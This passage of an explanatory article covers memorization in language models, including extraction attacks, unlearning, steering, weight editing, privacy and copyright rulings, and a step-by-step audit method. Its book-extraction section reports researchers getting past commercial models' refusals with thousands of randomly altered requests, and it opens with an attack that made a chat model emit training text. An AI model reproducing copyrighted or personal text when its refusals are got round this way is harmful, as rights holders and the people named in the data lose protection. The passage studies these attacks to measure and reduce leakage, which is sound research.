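They suspect that the input acted like the marker that separates documents in pretraining data, so the model began a new document as if there had been no conversation. If so, alignment had added a new way of responding without replacing the old one.

The attack also gave the researchers a set of passages they knew the model had memorized, which outsiders normally lack for a closed model. They ran the usual test for discoverable memorization on the 1,000 longest, giving the model all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed 3.5 percent exactly and came within five tokens on another 4 percent. An auditor relying on this test would have missed more than 90 percent of these passages, even though the model had already produced them word for word.

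A related OpenAI model with less conversational training, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, completed 75 percent of these passages exactly. This is strong evidence that the text survived later training, although OpenAI has not published how the two models are related. The 75 percent figure can't be applied to the training data as a whole, because every passage in the sample came from a successful attack. A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by running the standard test on the pre-alignment model, which outsiders usually can't obtain.

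### Whole books from commercial models

The attack worked only on that one model, and the researchers gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing. More recently, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply correctly reproduced at least 60 percent of the next short stretch in one unbroken run, they kept asking for more until the model refused, announced the end of the book or reached a query limit.

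Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. The table shows one run per model for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The last column counts only long, near-verbatim blocks of the book.

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
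| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

If a refusal first fails on the 258th attempt, its failure rate is probably around 0.4 percent, though a single run gives only a rough estimate. A tester who made one request would almost certainly have recorded that the safeguard worked.

GPT-4.1 stopped reproducing the book at the end of the first chapter, so its safeguards limited how much text it produced even after an altered request had got past them. This doesn't mean its weights contain less of the book, because the experiment tested the model and its safeguards together. A strict refusal policy could produce the same 4 percent whether the model had memorized one chapter or all of them.

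An outsider can use this procedure with little more than a novel's opening, so it comes much closer to testing extractable memorization than the usual 50-token test does. Ahmed and colleagues tried it on eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily, and most experiments extracted 10 percent of the book or less. But they extracted nearly all of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two in copyright and two in the public domain. They used different settings for each model and warn against using the results to rank the companies' overall risk. When they checked again in December 2025, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

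### Unlearning and the questions used to measure it

Alignment is a general change in behavior, while unlearning targets specific texts. The developer collects the texts to remove in a forget set and a sample of what the model should keep in a retain set. Training then minimizes

*λ* × (forget loss) + (retain loss)

where *λ* sets the balance between the two. The retain loss is usually ordinary prediction error, or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The forget loss varies more. Gradient ascent reverses normal training, so each step makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know" or to prefer a different answer.

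Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* that pushing a model away from its training can leave traces of the text if the push is too weak and damage the whole model if it is too strong. They also report that teaching substitute answers often has only a superficial effect, which appears when the model answers questions but not when it completes free text.

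Their own method works on attention, the part of the model that weights earlier tokens by their relevance to the next prediction. Dividing the attention scores by a temperature above 1 makes the weights more even. For example, two tokens with scores of 4 and 0 get weights of 0.98 and 0.02 at a temperature of 1, and 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 2. This makes factual words much harder to predict but affects words like "is" and "the" less. The researchers apply the change to a copy of the model, then train the original to imitate the copy's predictions on the forget set.

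The evaluation used TOFU, a benchmark with 200 fictitious authors and 20 questions and answers about each. A model first learns all the answers, and the unlearning method then has to remove those about some of the authors. The table shows results for removing ten authors, on scales from 0 to 100 where higher is better. Each unlearning method except the "I don't know" variant includes ordinary training on the retain set.

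| Method | Forgetting | Remaining ability |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 3.2 | 75.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 29.3 |
| Training to prefer another answer | 77.2 | 0.0 |
| Training to say "I don't know" (best variant) | 60.9 | 75.2 |
| Attention smoothing | 77.6 | 73.6 |

The two methods with the highest forgetting scores are almost equal on that measure, but one of them left the model with no measurable ability. Gradient ascent scored much better when removing only two authors (69.5 for forgetting and 66.6 for ability). Its collapse with ten authors probably reflects degenerate output. One component of the forgetting score measures how varied the model's words are, and because the score is a harmonic mean, one very low component pulls down the total.

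A high forgetting score on TOFU is better evidence of forgetting than a drop in exact matches alone, because it combines overlap with the true answer, the answer's probability and other measures of whether the model still reveals the answer. But the score is computed on the forget set, which also supplied the unlearning method's training examples. It shows that the model no longer answers those questions, not whether a differently worded question or the opening of a related passage would still elicit the answer.

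### The three MUSE measures

Another benchmark, MUSE, which Zare Zade and colleagues use to evaluate the removal of copyrighted text, separately measures three ways a text can remain in a model. The verbatim measure compares the model's continuation of the start of a forgotten text with the original. The knowledge measure tests whether the model can answer questions about the text's content. The privacy leakage measure uses membership inference to check whether someone can still tell that the text was in the training data. All three compare the model with one retrained without the forget set, which unlearning is supposed to imitate.

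The invented figures below, for a set of newspaper articles, show how a method can pass one of these measures and fail the others.

| Measure | Original model | After unlearning | Retrained without the articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the true continuation | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Questions answered correctly | 70% | 55% | 30% |
| AUC of the membership test | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The unlearned model passes the verbatim measure, since its continuations resemble the articles no more than a retrained model's would. It fails the knowledge measure because it still answers 55 percent of the questions correctly, 25 percentage points more than the retrained model.

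Unlearning lowers the membership test's AUC from 0.95 to 0.20, well below the 0.50 expected for a model that was not trained on the articles. The articles are now less predictable than comparable unseen text. An attacker who notices this can reverse the test, treating unusually low probability as a sign of membership, and get an AUC of 0.80. Lowering a text's probability as far as possible can therefore reveal that someone tried to remove it.

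The retrained model gives these measures a counterfactual baseline that a simple completion rate lacks. Retraining also takes more compute than any other part of the test, so these benchmarks work best when the model trained on the forget set in a small, separate stage. For text from the original pretraining data, the developer usually has to use matched controls instead.

### Finding the shortest prompt

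Most tests of unlearning use a fixed set of prompts. Adversarial compression instead searches for the best possible one. Schwarzschild (2024), in *Rethinking LLM memorization*, explains this definition, which comes from *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024). For a target text *y*, a program looks for the shortest prompt *x*\* that makes the model produce exactly *y* under greedy decoding. The adversarial compression ratio is

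ACR = (number of tokens in *y*) / (number of tokens in *x*\*)

If a five-token prompt produces a 20-token quotation, the ratio of output length to prompt length is 4. The text counts as memorized if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which the experiments set to 1. The idea is that when a prompt is shorter than the text it produces, the rest of the information must come from the weights. A threshold of 1 also rules out prompts that contain the whole text and ask the model to repeat it.

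Schwarzschild et al. consider the standard completion test too easy to evade, and their unlearning experiments support this criticism. They trained models on synthetic data and then made moderate attempts to remove it. Completion tests suggested that the models had forgotten the text, but short optimized prompts still produced it, with compression ratios not much lower than before unlearning.

The definition also gave sensible results on other data. Famous quotations had high ratios, Wikipedia sentences had intermediate ones, and random sequences and news articles published after the models' training had low ones.

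Cooper and colleagues object that a ratio above 1 does not prove memorization, because the same kind of search can succeed on text the model never saw, as it did with Jalen Brunson's 2026 remark. Both results can be correct, since news articles can have low ratios in general even if an occasional short, predictable sentence has a high one.

A rough calculation shows why the threshold of 1 can fail. Each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry up to 15 bits of information. If a model needs only three bits per token to encode ordinary prose, a 50-token sentence takes 150 bits. Ten prompt tokens can carry that much, so in principle they could make the model produce a sentence it has never seen that is five times as long as the prompt. Real searches are less efficient, but counting tokens alone can't show where the information came from. Schwarzschild mentions a stricter test that compares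 the ratio with how well a language model not trained on the text can compress it.

The objection weakens the general definition more than the finding about unlearning. An evaluator could settle the unlearning case by running the same search on a model that never trained on the synthetic data. If the unlearned model has a ratio of 2.0 and the other model has 0.7, the text is still in the weights. If both have ratios near 2.0, the high ratio probably comes mostly from the optimized prompt. When no such model exists, the conformal test can be used instead, because controls that respond equally well to optimized prompts raise the threshold.

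A short optimized prompt is also only one way to bring a text back. Later fine-tuning can restore recall that unlearning had suppressed.

### Steering away from exact copies

Steering changes a model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far at each layer. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) try to change this state only where the model seems to be recalling a specific text. To find those places, they look for tokens that the model predicts better than a reference model with less exposure to the text. TRAP makes the same kind of comparison during training.

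From these comparisons, they calculate a direction *u* for detecting recall and a direction *v* for disrupting it. During generation, the program measures how strongly the hidden state *h* points along *u*. In the basic version, if the strength exceeds a threshold, the program replaces the hidden state with

*h*′ = *h* − *β* (*u* · *h*) *v*

and otherwise leaves it alone. A larger *β* makes the correction stronger. The reference model is needed only to find the directions, so the method adds almost nothing to the cost of generating text.

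In the main test on Pythia 2.8B, the share of sequences the model reproduced exactly fell from 52.9 to 6.9 percent, but its perplexity on other text rose from 21.8 to 28.3, a substantial loss of predictive ability. A separate experiment examined what the model wrote instead of exact copies. An output counted as "similar only" if it was not an exact copy but had an embedding similarity above 0.8 with the original.

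| Strength *β* | Exact copy | Similar only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.535 | 0.307 | 0.842 |
| 1 | 0.248 | 0.356 | 0.604 |
| 3 | 0.141 | 0.299 | 0.440 |
| 5 | 0.107 | 0.259 | 0.366 |
| 30 | 0.046 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

With weak steering, exact copying fell by more than half, while the share of outputs that were only similar rose from 0.307 to 0.356. This rise was modest, since the share would have reached 0.594 if every lost copy had become a similar passage. The last column shows that the two categories combined also fell. Stronger steering reduced both, but may have lowered the quality of the text.

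Zhang and colleagues call this experiment exploratory and point out that embedding similarity can't distinguish between information learned from a text and an ordinary resemblance to it. They don't claim that steering prevents a model from paraphrasing a text or reusing its ideas, and they say that the information remains in the unchanged weights.

The gap between the two definitions was wider in another of their comparisons, which used a different similarity threshold. On Pythia 2.8B, exact copies fell from 46.1 to 8.9 percent, a reduction of about four fifths, while outputs that were only approximate copies fell from 42.2 to 34.1 percent, about one fifth. A developer who reported only the exact rate would leave out the smaller reduction.

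Steering worked much less well on personal data when the training set contained more copies of each record. The researchers planted 100 fictional customer records in the training data of Qwen2.5-7B and tried to extract each person's email address, phone number and account number. With three copies of each record, strong steering cut the share of complete records the model revealed from 77 percent to 1 percent, but its score on a mathematics test fell from 61 to 22 percent. With eight copies, the model still revealed 84 percent of the complete records and every email address. A test that counted only complete records would have shown some improvement even though steering protected none of the email addresses.

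### When lower probability is weak evidence

Another approach to personal data uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A developer looks for a feature that seems to represent, say, phone numbers, and suppresses it. If the log-probability of the true number then falls, the developer concludes that the feature caused the leak.

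Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tested that conclusion. They trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on synthetic clinical notes, each ending with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. Testing three layers per model and four kinds of data gave 36 cases. In each case, they followed earlier studies in selecting the feature whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of the personal data, but added two checks.

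One check used the rank of each correct token among all possible tokens. A token's log-probability can fall by 0.3 without changing its rank. For example, a digit whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.67 still ranks first, so greedy decoding still produces it. The other check changed the hidden state by the same amount in a random direction. If the random change does as much damage as the selected one, the developer has no evidence that the chosen feature was specifically related to the data.

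Judged by log-probability alone, 17 of the 36 cases looked successful. Only one of them also made the data harder to reach by rank and had at least five times the effect of a random change on both measures. That case, suppressing names at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, changed the model's scores on three benchmarks by at most one point. In two of the other cases, scores fell by between 12 and 34 points. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 20 randomly chosen features from the same autoencoder all suppressed names more than the selected feature did.

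An intervention that fails these checks may still reduce leakage. The checks test whether it acts specifically on the personal data, and a company that only wants fewer phone numbers in its model's output might accept a less specific intervention. But if random damage to the model reduces leakage just as much, the intervention may work by making the model worse in general, and there is little reason to expect the reduction to hold under other prompts.

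In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues found that email addresses were the only data type with a clear sign of memorization in all three models. Phone numbers and patient IDs showed almost none. Making a phone number less probable can't count as removing it if the model never memorized it, so an evaluator should confirm that the model memorized the data before scoring its suppression.

### Two ways of testing an edited model

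In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test of memorization. They searched ten million sentences from OLMo-7B's training data and found 6,831 likely cases. They then had the model generate each continuation without help and kept only the 634 that it reproduced with a BLEU score of at least 0.75.

One method edits individual neurons, each of which adds a fixed pattern to the hidden state whenever it is active. It finds neurons that push the model towards the next memorized word and changes their patterns to weaken that push. It makes at most five such changes per passage, at the positions where the expected suppression is largest relative to the change in the weights.

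The researchers generated 21 outputs from each passage's original prefix, using greedy decoding, beam search and sampling. They counted a passage as recoverable if any of its outputs reached the BLEU threshold. After editing, 155 of the 634 passages (24.45 percent) remained recoverable, compared with 32.02 percent for the closest earlier method.

This test is much harder to pass than checking one greedy output for an exact match, because it counts near matches and allows repeated attempts. It still uses only one prefix per passage. Hakimi and colleagues accordingly claim only that the method suppresses a continuation from a given prefix, not that it removes the underlying information. The result may be slightly optimistic, since 240 of the 634 passages were used to develop the method.

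In *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026) leave the original weights unchanged and insert a new layer just before the model predicts the next token. The layer compresses the hidden state and is meant to keep general meaning while losing the detail needed for exact recall. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with passages from four books, including *Animal Farm* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. They measured the probability of sampling the exact suffix from its true prefix and report that it fell substantially.

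The experiment's control is an ordinary layer trained on the same data in the same position. Without it, any reduction might be due to the extra training rather than the compression.

The 21-output test catches near-copies but can miss a passage that appears once in a thousand samples. The probabilistic test catches such rare copies only if they are exact. Measuring the probability of near-verbatim output would catch both rare and altered copies. None of these methods would test whether the models can still answer questions about the passages.

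### When reducing copies in use is enough

A mitigation can succeed even if it leaves information in the weights. If a company keeps its weights private, users can reach the model only through the company's service, so they can't remove an added layer, switch off steering or freely choose a decoding rule. The company can also limit queries and block an attack once it learns of one. For a publisher worried about readers getting its articles from a chatbot, the number of copies that reach users may be the right measure.

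The ChatGPT attack partly supports this view. It produced 10,000 passages of training text, but the attackers could not choose which ones. The risk that it would expose a particular address was therefore much smaller than that total might suggest, although the people whose details did appear had no protection. The book experiments are more worrying for a rights holder because the person writing the prompt chooses the work.

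According to Ahmed and colleagues, the courts in both US judgments they discuss noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could output substantial copies of their works. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court went further and found that text memorized in a model's weights can itself be an infringing copy, though the decision was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. A company that can show only that its model outputs less memorized text would therefore have a stronger defense in the US cases than in the German one.

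The argument for measuring output depends on users having access to the model only through the company's service. If the company later releases the weights or lets customers train the model further, a low rate of copying through that service is no longer good evidence of safety. It is never good evidence for an open-weight model, since users can leave out the added layer or the steering.

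## Choosing a definition for the harm and auditing a mitigation

A chatbot can stop returning exact copies of training passages and still give out someone's phone number. Before choosing a test, an evaluator therefore has to know which harm the developer wants to prevent.

### Matching the test to the harm

Suppose one web page in the training data lists a woman's phone number. The harm occurs when someone who knows her name gets the number from the model, so the evaluator should give the model her name and ask for her number, in several wordings, and check only whether the digits match.

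A low success rate can still be dangerous here because a stalker can ask repeatedly. If the model gives the right number in one answer out of 200, someone who asks 2,000 times will see it about ten times, and it will stand out if the wrong answers vary enough that each appears only once or twice. The evaluator should therefore measure the probability of the number over many attempts and compare it with the probability of decoy numbers from outside the training data.

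The harm from a copied chapter depends on how much continuous text a reader can get. A model might complete 40 percent of a chapter's 50-token passages, but if each one needs its own prompt from the book, only someone who already has the book can extract them. A model that recites the same amount in one run from the opening line is a much better substitute for buying the book. A suitable test gives the model only what a reader would know, lets it continue, and allows for small differences from the original. This combines extractable and approximate memorization, and the evaluator reports the longest near-verbatim block and the share of the chapter recovered. Ahmed and colleagues ran their book experiments in roughly this way.

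Matching wording won't detect unattributed paraphrase. If a model presents the argument of a little-known essay as its own, the author loses credit even if no sentence is the same, and copyright may not help because it doesn't protect ideas. The evaluator needs a counterfactual comparison, ideally between models that differ only in whether they trained on the essay. The evaluator could ask both models the question that the essay answers, then have readers who don't know which model wrote which answer pick the one that follows the essay more closely. If readers pick the model that trained on the essay in 52 of 100 pairs, the result is consistent with chance, while 80 of 100 would be strong evidence of influence. Few evaluators have the resources to retrain a model for this, and no established test needs fewer resources.

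A record can also cause harm without appearing in any output. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on hospital data. Anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data has learned that the person was a patient. Completion rates don't measure this harm, so the evaluator should use membership inference or a counterfactual comparison instead.

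Even then, an average can hide the people at risk. If an attacker can identify five patients in 1,000 with certainty but has to guess about the rest, the AUC is 0.5025, almost the same as random guessing. The evaluator should report how many records the attacker identifies correctly at a very low false-positive rate. A low false-positive rate also matters to an author who wants to prove that a company trained on her book, although a positive result helps her instead of harming her.

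### Is verbatim recall overrated as a privacy threat?

In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li argued in October 2025 that language models threaten privacy in ways other than memorization. They divide privacy incidents involving these models into five kinds, only one of which is the leakage of training data. The others are the exposure of stored chats, leaks through agents that handle a user's documents, guesses about personal attributes such as age or location, and the gathering of scattered public details about one person. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of somebody's cat in a comment in a web page's code. People use such names to recover passwords, and the tool could find this one by searching the web, whether or not the model had memorized it.

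Mireshghallah and Li also reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They found that 92 percent dealt with either memorization of training data or cryptographic protection of chats, which supports their claim that researchers neglect other privacy threats. The figure doesn't show how much attention went to memorization alone, and counting papers can't show which threat does the most damage.

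One reply is that training data are becoming more private. Mireshghallah and Li say that the text models reproduce is often already public, but they also document how companies train on their users' conversations. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic began training on consumer chats unless users opted out, and extended how long it keeps those chats from 30 days to five years. A model that memorizes such a chat contains text that a search engine could not find.

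Memorized data are also unusually hard to remove. A company can delete a stored chat or fix a faulty agent, but KC and colleagues point out that a model may not hold a personal detail as a separate record that someone could look up, correct or erase. They argue that memorization is itself data processing that needs a legal justification, even if nobody extracts the data, and that the harm grows as the data become easier to obtain. They also describe the opposing view, that memorized data resemble files in a system nobody has yet broken into, so the developer's main duty is to keep extraction unlikely.

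The criticism is stronger against verbatim tests than against concern about memorization in general, since tests for facts and membership cover some of the leaks that verbatim tests miss. It is also a good reason not to treat a successful memorization audit as proof that a service protects privacy, because the audit can't detect what an agent reveals from a user's inbox. An evaluator should also switch off web search and any feature that stores earlier chats, or the answers may come from those sources instead of the model's training.

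### What regulators and courts look for

European data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issues guidance to the national authorities that assess such claims. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood both of someone extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and of someone obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

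Several details of the opinion correspond to choices in an audit.

- Direct extraction includes probabilistic extraction, so one greedy output per passage is not enough.
- The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the data, which a low average rate can't establish.
- Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including the cost and time involved. This amounts to a query budget, although the opinion gives no number.
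- A public model may need more testing than one that only a company's employees can use, and the assessment should allow for the possibility that a model leaks.

The EDPB also warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. It does not give a number for "insignificant", and it leaves each decision to the authority handling the case. A developer therefore can't calculate a pass mark in advance, but it can keep the records the EDPB asks for in its opinion, including who tested the model, when, how and to what extent.

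Copyright courts have had to decide whether a model's weights can be a copy of a work. GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich regional court, Landgericht (LG) München I, ruled mostly in GEMA's favor in November 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* ["Unlawful reproduction through memorization of works in and by an AI language model"], 2025).

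GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and then asked for the chorus and individual verses. They used custom assistants with web search switched off. The chatbot's versions differed from the originals but were clearly recognizable, and both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. OpenAI replied that a user can provoke such outputs. To show this, it gave the chatbot a riddle of 13 small tasks, such as giving another phrase for "without breath" and multiplying six by six. The combined answers produced two lines from each of two songs. The court thought this riddle had little in common with asking for the lyrics, and that the comparison supported GEMA's case.

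The court's test is close to extractable memorization with approximate matching. The prompts required no knowledge of a song beyond its title, and the court accepted a recognizable version of the lyrics. It used no matched controls, but ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. This reasoning is convincing for a whole song, but less so for a short chorus made of common phrases. An evaluator could check the shorter texts by asking the model for the lyrics of similar songs released after its training.

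LG München I then held that the weights contained copies. Under German and EU law, a work can be copied in any form, and the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which stores music in compressed form and still counts as a copy. GEMA did not have to locate a separate record of each song in the model. A copy could exist even if perceiving it required special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. The court separately prohibited copying the lyrics in the models and reproducing them in the chatbot's outputs.

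A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes the judge's conclusion that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" and do not store one.

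The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. In Munich, the court had evidence that the models could reproduce the lyrics and concluded that the models had memorized them. In London, according to Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty acknowledged that the weights did not store its works. The passage of the London judgment quoted in TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* concerns a model that "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works", so the judgment doesn't settle what an English court would decide about a language model that demonstrably reproduces a novel.

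Appeals could change both results. The published Munich judgment lists an appeal to the city's higher regional court, with no date for a decision. In London, the judge allowed Getty to appeal because no court had previously considered the question and the appeal had a real prospect of success, as she explains in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists that appeal as pending in its case tracker entry, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. Tobitt (2025) reports Getty's argument that something can be an infringing copy even if no actual copy was made. If the appeal court accepts this, a test showing that the weights hold no memorized works might not protect a developer.

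Some legal claims don't depend on memorization. In July 2026, LG München I (2026) ordered a company not to copy certain songs in the United States to train a music-generating model. Showing that the finished model can't reproduce the works doesn't remove a developer's liability for copying them into its training set.

An output filter helps only if the law regulates what users receive. With a filter that caught every recognizable version of the lyrics, OpenAI could comply with the Munich order on outputs, but it would still violate the order on copying in the models because a filter doesn't change the weights. The EDPB similarly notes that measures applied to outputs may make it harder to get personal data through queries without preventing extraction by someone with direct access to the model. A developer who has to meet requirements on both outputs and weights needs a mitigation that changes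 the weights, and needs to test the model without the filter.

### What each kind of mitigation targets

The table compares the mitigations from the previous three sections with five ways of detecting memorization. "Targets" means developers built or tuned the method to lower that measure. "May lower" means the method can reduce the measure as a side effect, by an amount the evaluator has to test. "Unchanged" means neither the method's design nor published results give a reason to expect a reduction. The last column covers both counterfactual memorization and membership inference.

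| Mitigation | Exact copy from the true prefix | Copy from an outsider's prompt | Near-verbatim copy | Facts in other words | Effect of training on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match filter or MemFree | Targets | Targets | May lower | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| TokenSwap | Targets | May lower | May lower | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Near access-free outputs | Targets | Targets | Targets | May lower | May lower |
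| Deduplication | May lower | Targets | May lower | May lower | May rise for the remaining copy |
| Goldfish loss | Targets | May lower | May lower | May lower | May lower |
| Differential privacy | May lower | May lower | May lower | May lower | Targets |
| TRAP | May lower | May lower | May lower | May lower | Targets |
| Alignment | May lower | Targets | May lower | May lower | Unchanged |
| Unlearning trained on passages | Targets | May lower | May lower | May lower | May lower |
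| Unlearning trained on questions | May lower | May lower | May lower | Targets | May lower |
| Weight editing | Targets | May lower | Targets | May lower | May lower |
| Steering | Targets | May lower | May lower | May lower | Unchanged |

The entries for filters, decoding rules, near access-free outputs and steering apply only while the mitigation is running. The entries also describe typical versions of each method. For example, a filter that compares meanings instead of strings would target something different from the filters tested so far.

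The table uses "may lower" for effects of very different sizes. For example, it applies the label to goldfish loss both for ordinary book passages, where the method greatly reduced copying, and for invented drug names, which it protected poorly. An evaluator can use the table to decide which tests to add, but the table can't replace those tests.

### The audit in order

1. **State the harm and the access.** Write down whom the leak would hurt, who would be writing the prompts, and whether that person has the service, the weights or part of the protected text.
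2. **Name the target definition.** The developer should say which measure the mitigation was built or tuned to lower.
3. **Choose at least two other definitions.** One should be the closest match to the harm, if the target definition isn't. Another should be one that the mitigation was not designed to lower.
4. **Fix the rules before seeing any results.** These include the passages, prompts, decoding rule, tolerance, threshold and query budget.
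5. **Measure before and after, with matched controls.** Run every test in the same way on the original and the mitigated model, and include the controls both times.
6. **Report each result separately.** Give the number of passages, the control result and the conditions of the test next to each rate.

Fixing the rules early matters because arbitrary choices of prompt and matching rule significantly affect measured memorization rates, as *Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?* reports. The query budget should follow from the access, and it also sets the threshold for a probabilistic test. For example, a passage needs a probability of about 0.03 in each attempt to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts.

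Which passages to test depends on what the developer claims. If the developer claims that a training method reduces memorization in general, the audit needs passages that the developer didn't use for tuning. If an unlearning method is supposed to remove particular articles, the evaluator has to test those articles, but should use prompts that were not part of the unlearning.

### An example with 1,000 passages

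In this invented case, a newspaper shows non-subscribers the first few lines of each article. A company has trained its chatbot to stop completing these articles and wants to check whether this worked. The harm is that a reader could paste the free preview into the chatbot and get the rest of the article. A true prefix is therefore a realistic prompt here, although outsiders usually wouldn't have one. The company assumes that a reader makes at most 100 attempts and has no access to the weights.

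The target definition is exact completion of a 50-token suffix under greedy decoding. The evaluator adds three other tests:

- **Probabilistic verbatim.** A passage counts if 100 samples would include an exact copy with a probability of at least 95 percent.
- **Near-verbatim.** The same threshold applies, but any version within five token edits counts as a copy.
- **Facts.** The evaluator asks one question per passage, about a detail that only this newspaper reported, and counts correct answers.

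She draws 1,000 passages at random from the articles in the training data and takes 1,000 controls from articles the newspaper published after the training cutoff. The control results are the same before and after the mitigation. She subtracts them from the results for the training passages to get the net figures.

| Test | Before | After | Controls | Net before | Net after | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
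| Greedy verbatim | 80 | 1 | 0 | 80 | 1 | 99% |
| Probabilistic verbatim | 120 | 60 | 1 | 119 | 59 | 50% |
| Near-verbatim | 160 | 140 | 4 | 156 | 136 | 13% |
| Facts answered | 300 | 295 | 200 | 100 | 95 | 5% |

The greedy result shows only that the model now completes one of these passages in its most probable output, compared with 80 before. The company can't conclude that the model has forgotten the articles. It should also be careful about extending the result to the whole archive, because one success in 1,000 random passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval), or 6,000 passages in an archive of a million.

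Based on the probabilistic test, the company can claim it halved the number of passages that a reader could get word for word within 100 attempts. That is a real improvement, but a reader could still get 60 passages, and at least 59 of them passed the greedy test. If the company had stopped after the target test, it would have reported these passages as fixed.

The near-verbatim test is closest to the harm, since a reader who wants a free article will accept small changes to the text. Under this test, the company can claim a reduction of only about an eighth. Every passage that passes the probabilistic verbatim test also passes the near-verbatim test, which allows up to five edits. The number of passages that counted only as near-copies therefore rose from 160 − 120 = 40 before the mitigation to 140 − 60 = 80 afterwards, which means the mitigation mostly turned exact copies into slightly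 altered ones.

The facts test doesn't support the claim that the model has lost the articles' content. Before the mitigation, the model's 300 correct answers covered 30 percent of the passages. It also answered 200 of the control questions correctly, presumably by guessing or by reasoning from general knowledge, so only about 100 of the 300 answers are evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues call this kind of difference, expressed as a rate, the calibrated memorization rate. It describes the whole sample and can't show which 100 answers came from the articles.

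The difference is also likely to be an underestimate, because some memorized facts are ones that the model could have guessed anyway. If one question in five is guessable regardless of whether the model has memorized the answer, the memorized share *m* satisfies

0.30 = *m* + 0.20 × (1 − *m*)

This gives *m* = 12.5 percent instead of 10. After the mitigation it is about 11.9 percent, so the reduction is still 5 percent.

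A net loss of five correct answers may be due to chance. The evaluator tested the same passages twice, so she can count how many answers changed in each direction. If the model lost five correct answers and gained none, a sign test gives a probability of about 6 percent that chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided. If it lost 25 and gained 20, the difference would be unremarkable. The near-verbatim result needs the same check. Losing 20 copies and gaining none is strong evidence of an effect, but chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as 60 lost and 40 gained about 6 percent of the time.

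The unchanged controls matter too. If the number of correct control answers had also fallen by five, from 200 to 195, the net figure would have been 100 both before and after, and the mitigation would most likely have made the model slightly worse at answering questions in general.

Averaging the four reductions into one score would give the company about 42 percent, which isn't the reduction in any kind of leak. The average would also rise if the evaluator added another greedy test with a slightly different prompt, although the model would be no safer.

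The results hold only for the access the company assumed. If it later released the weights, someone could draw 100,000 samples from each prefix, and the threshold for one attempt would drop from 0.03 to 0.00003. More passages would probably count as extractable in both the original and mitigated models. The 50 percent reduction might be larger or smaller, so the evaluator would have to repeat the probabilistic and near-verbatim tests with the new budget.
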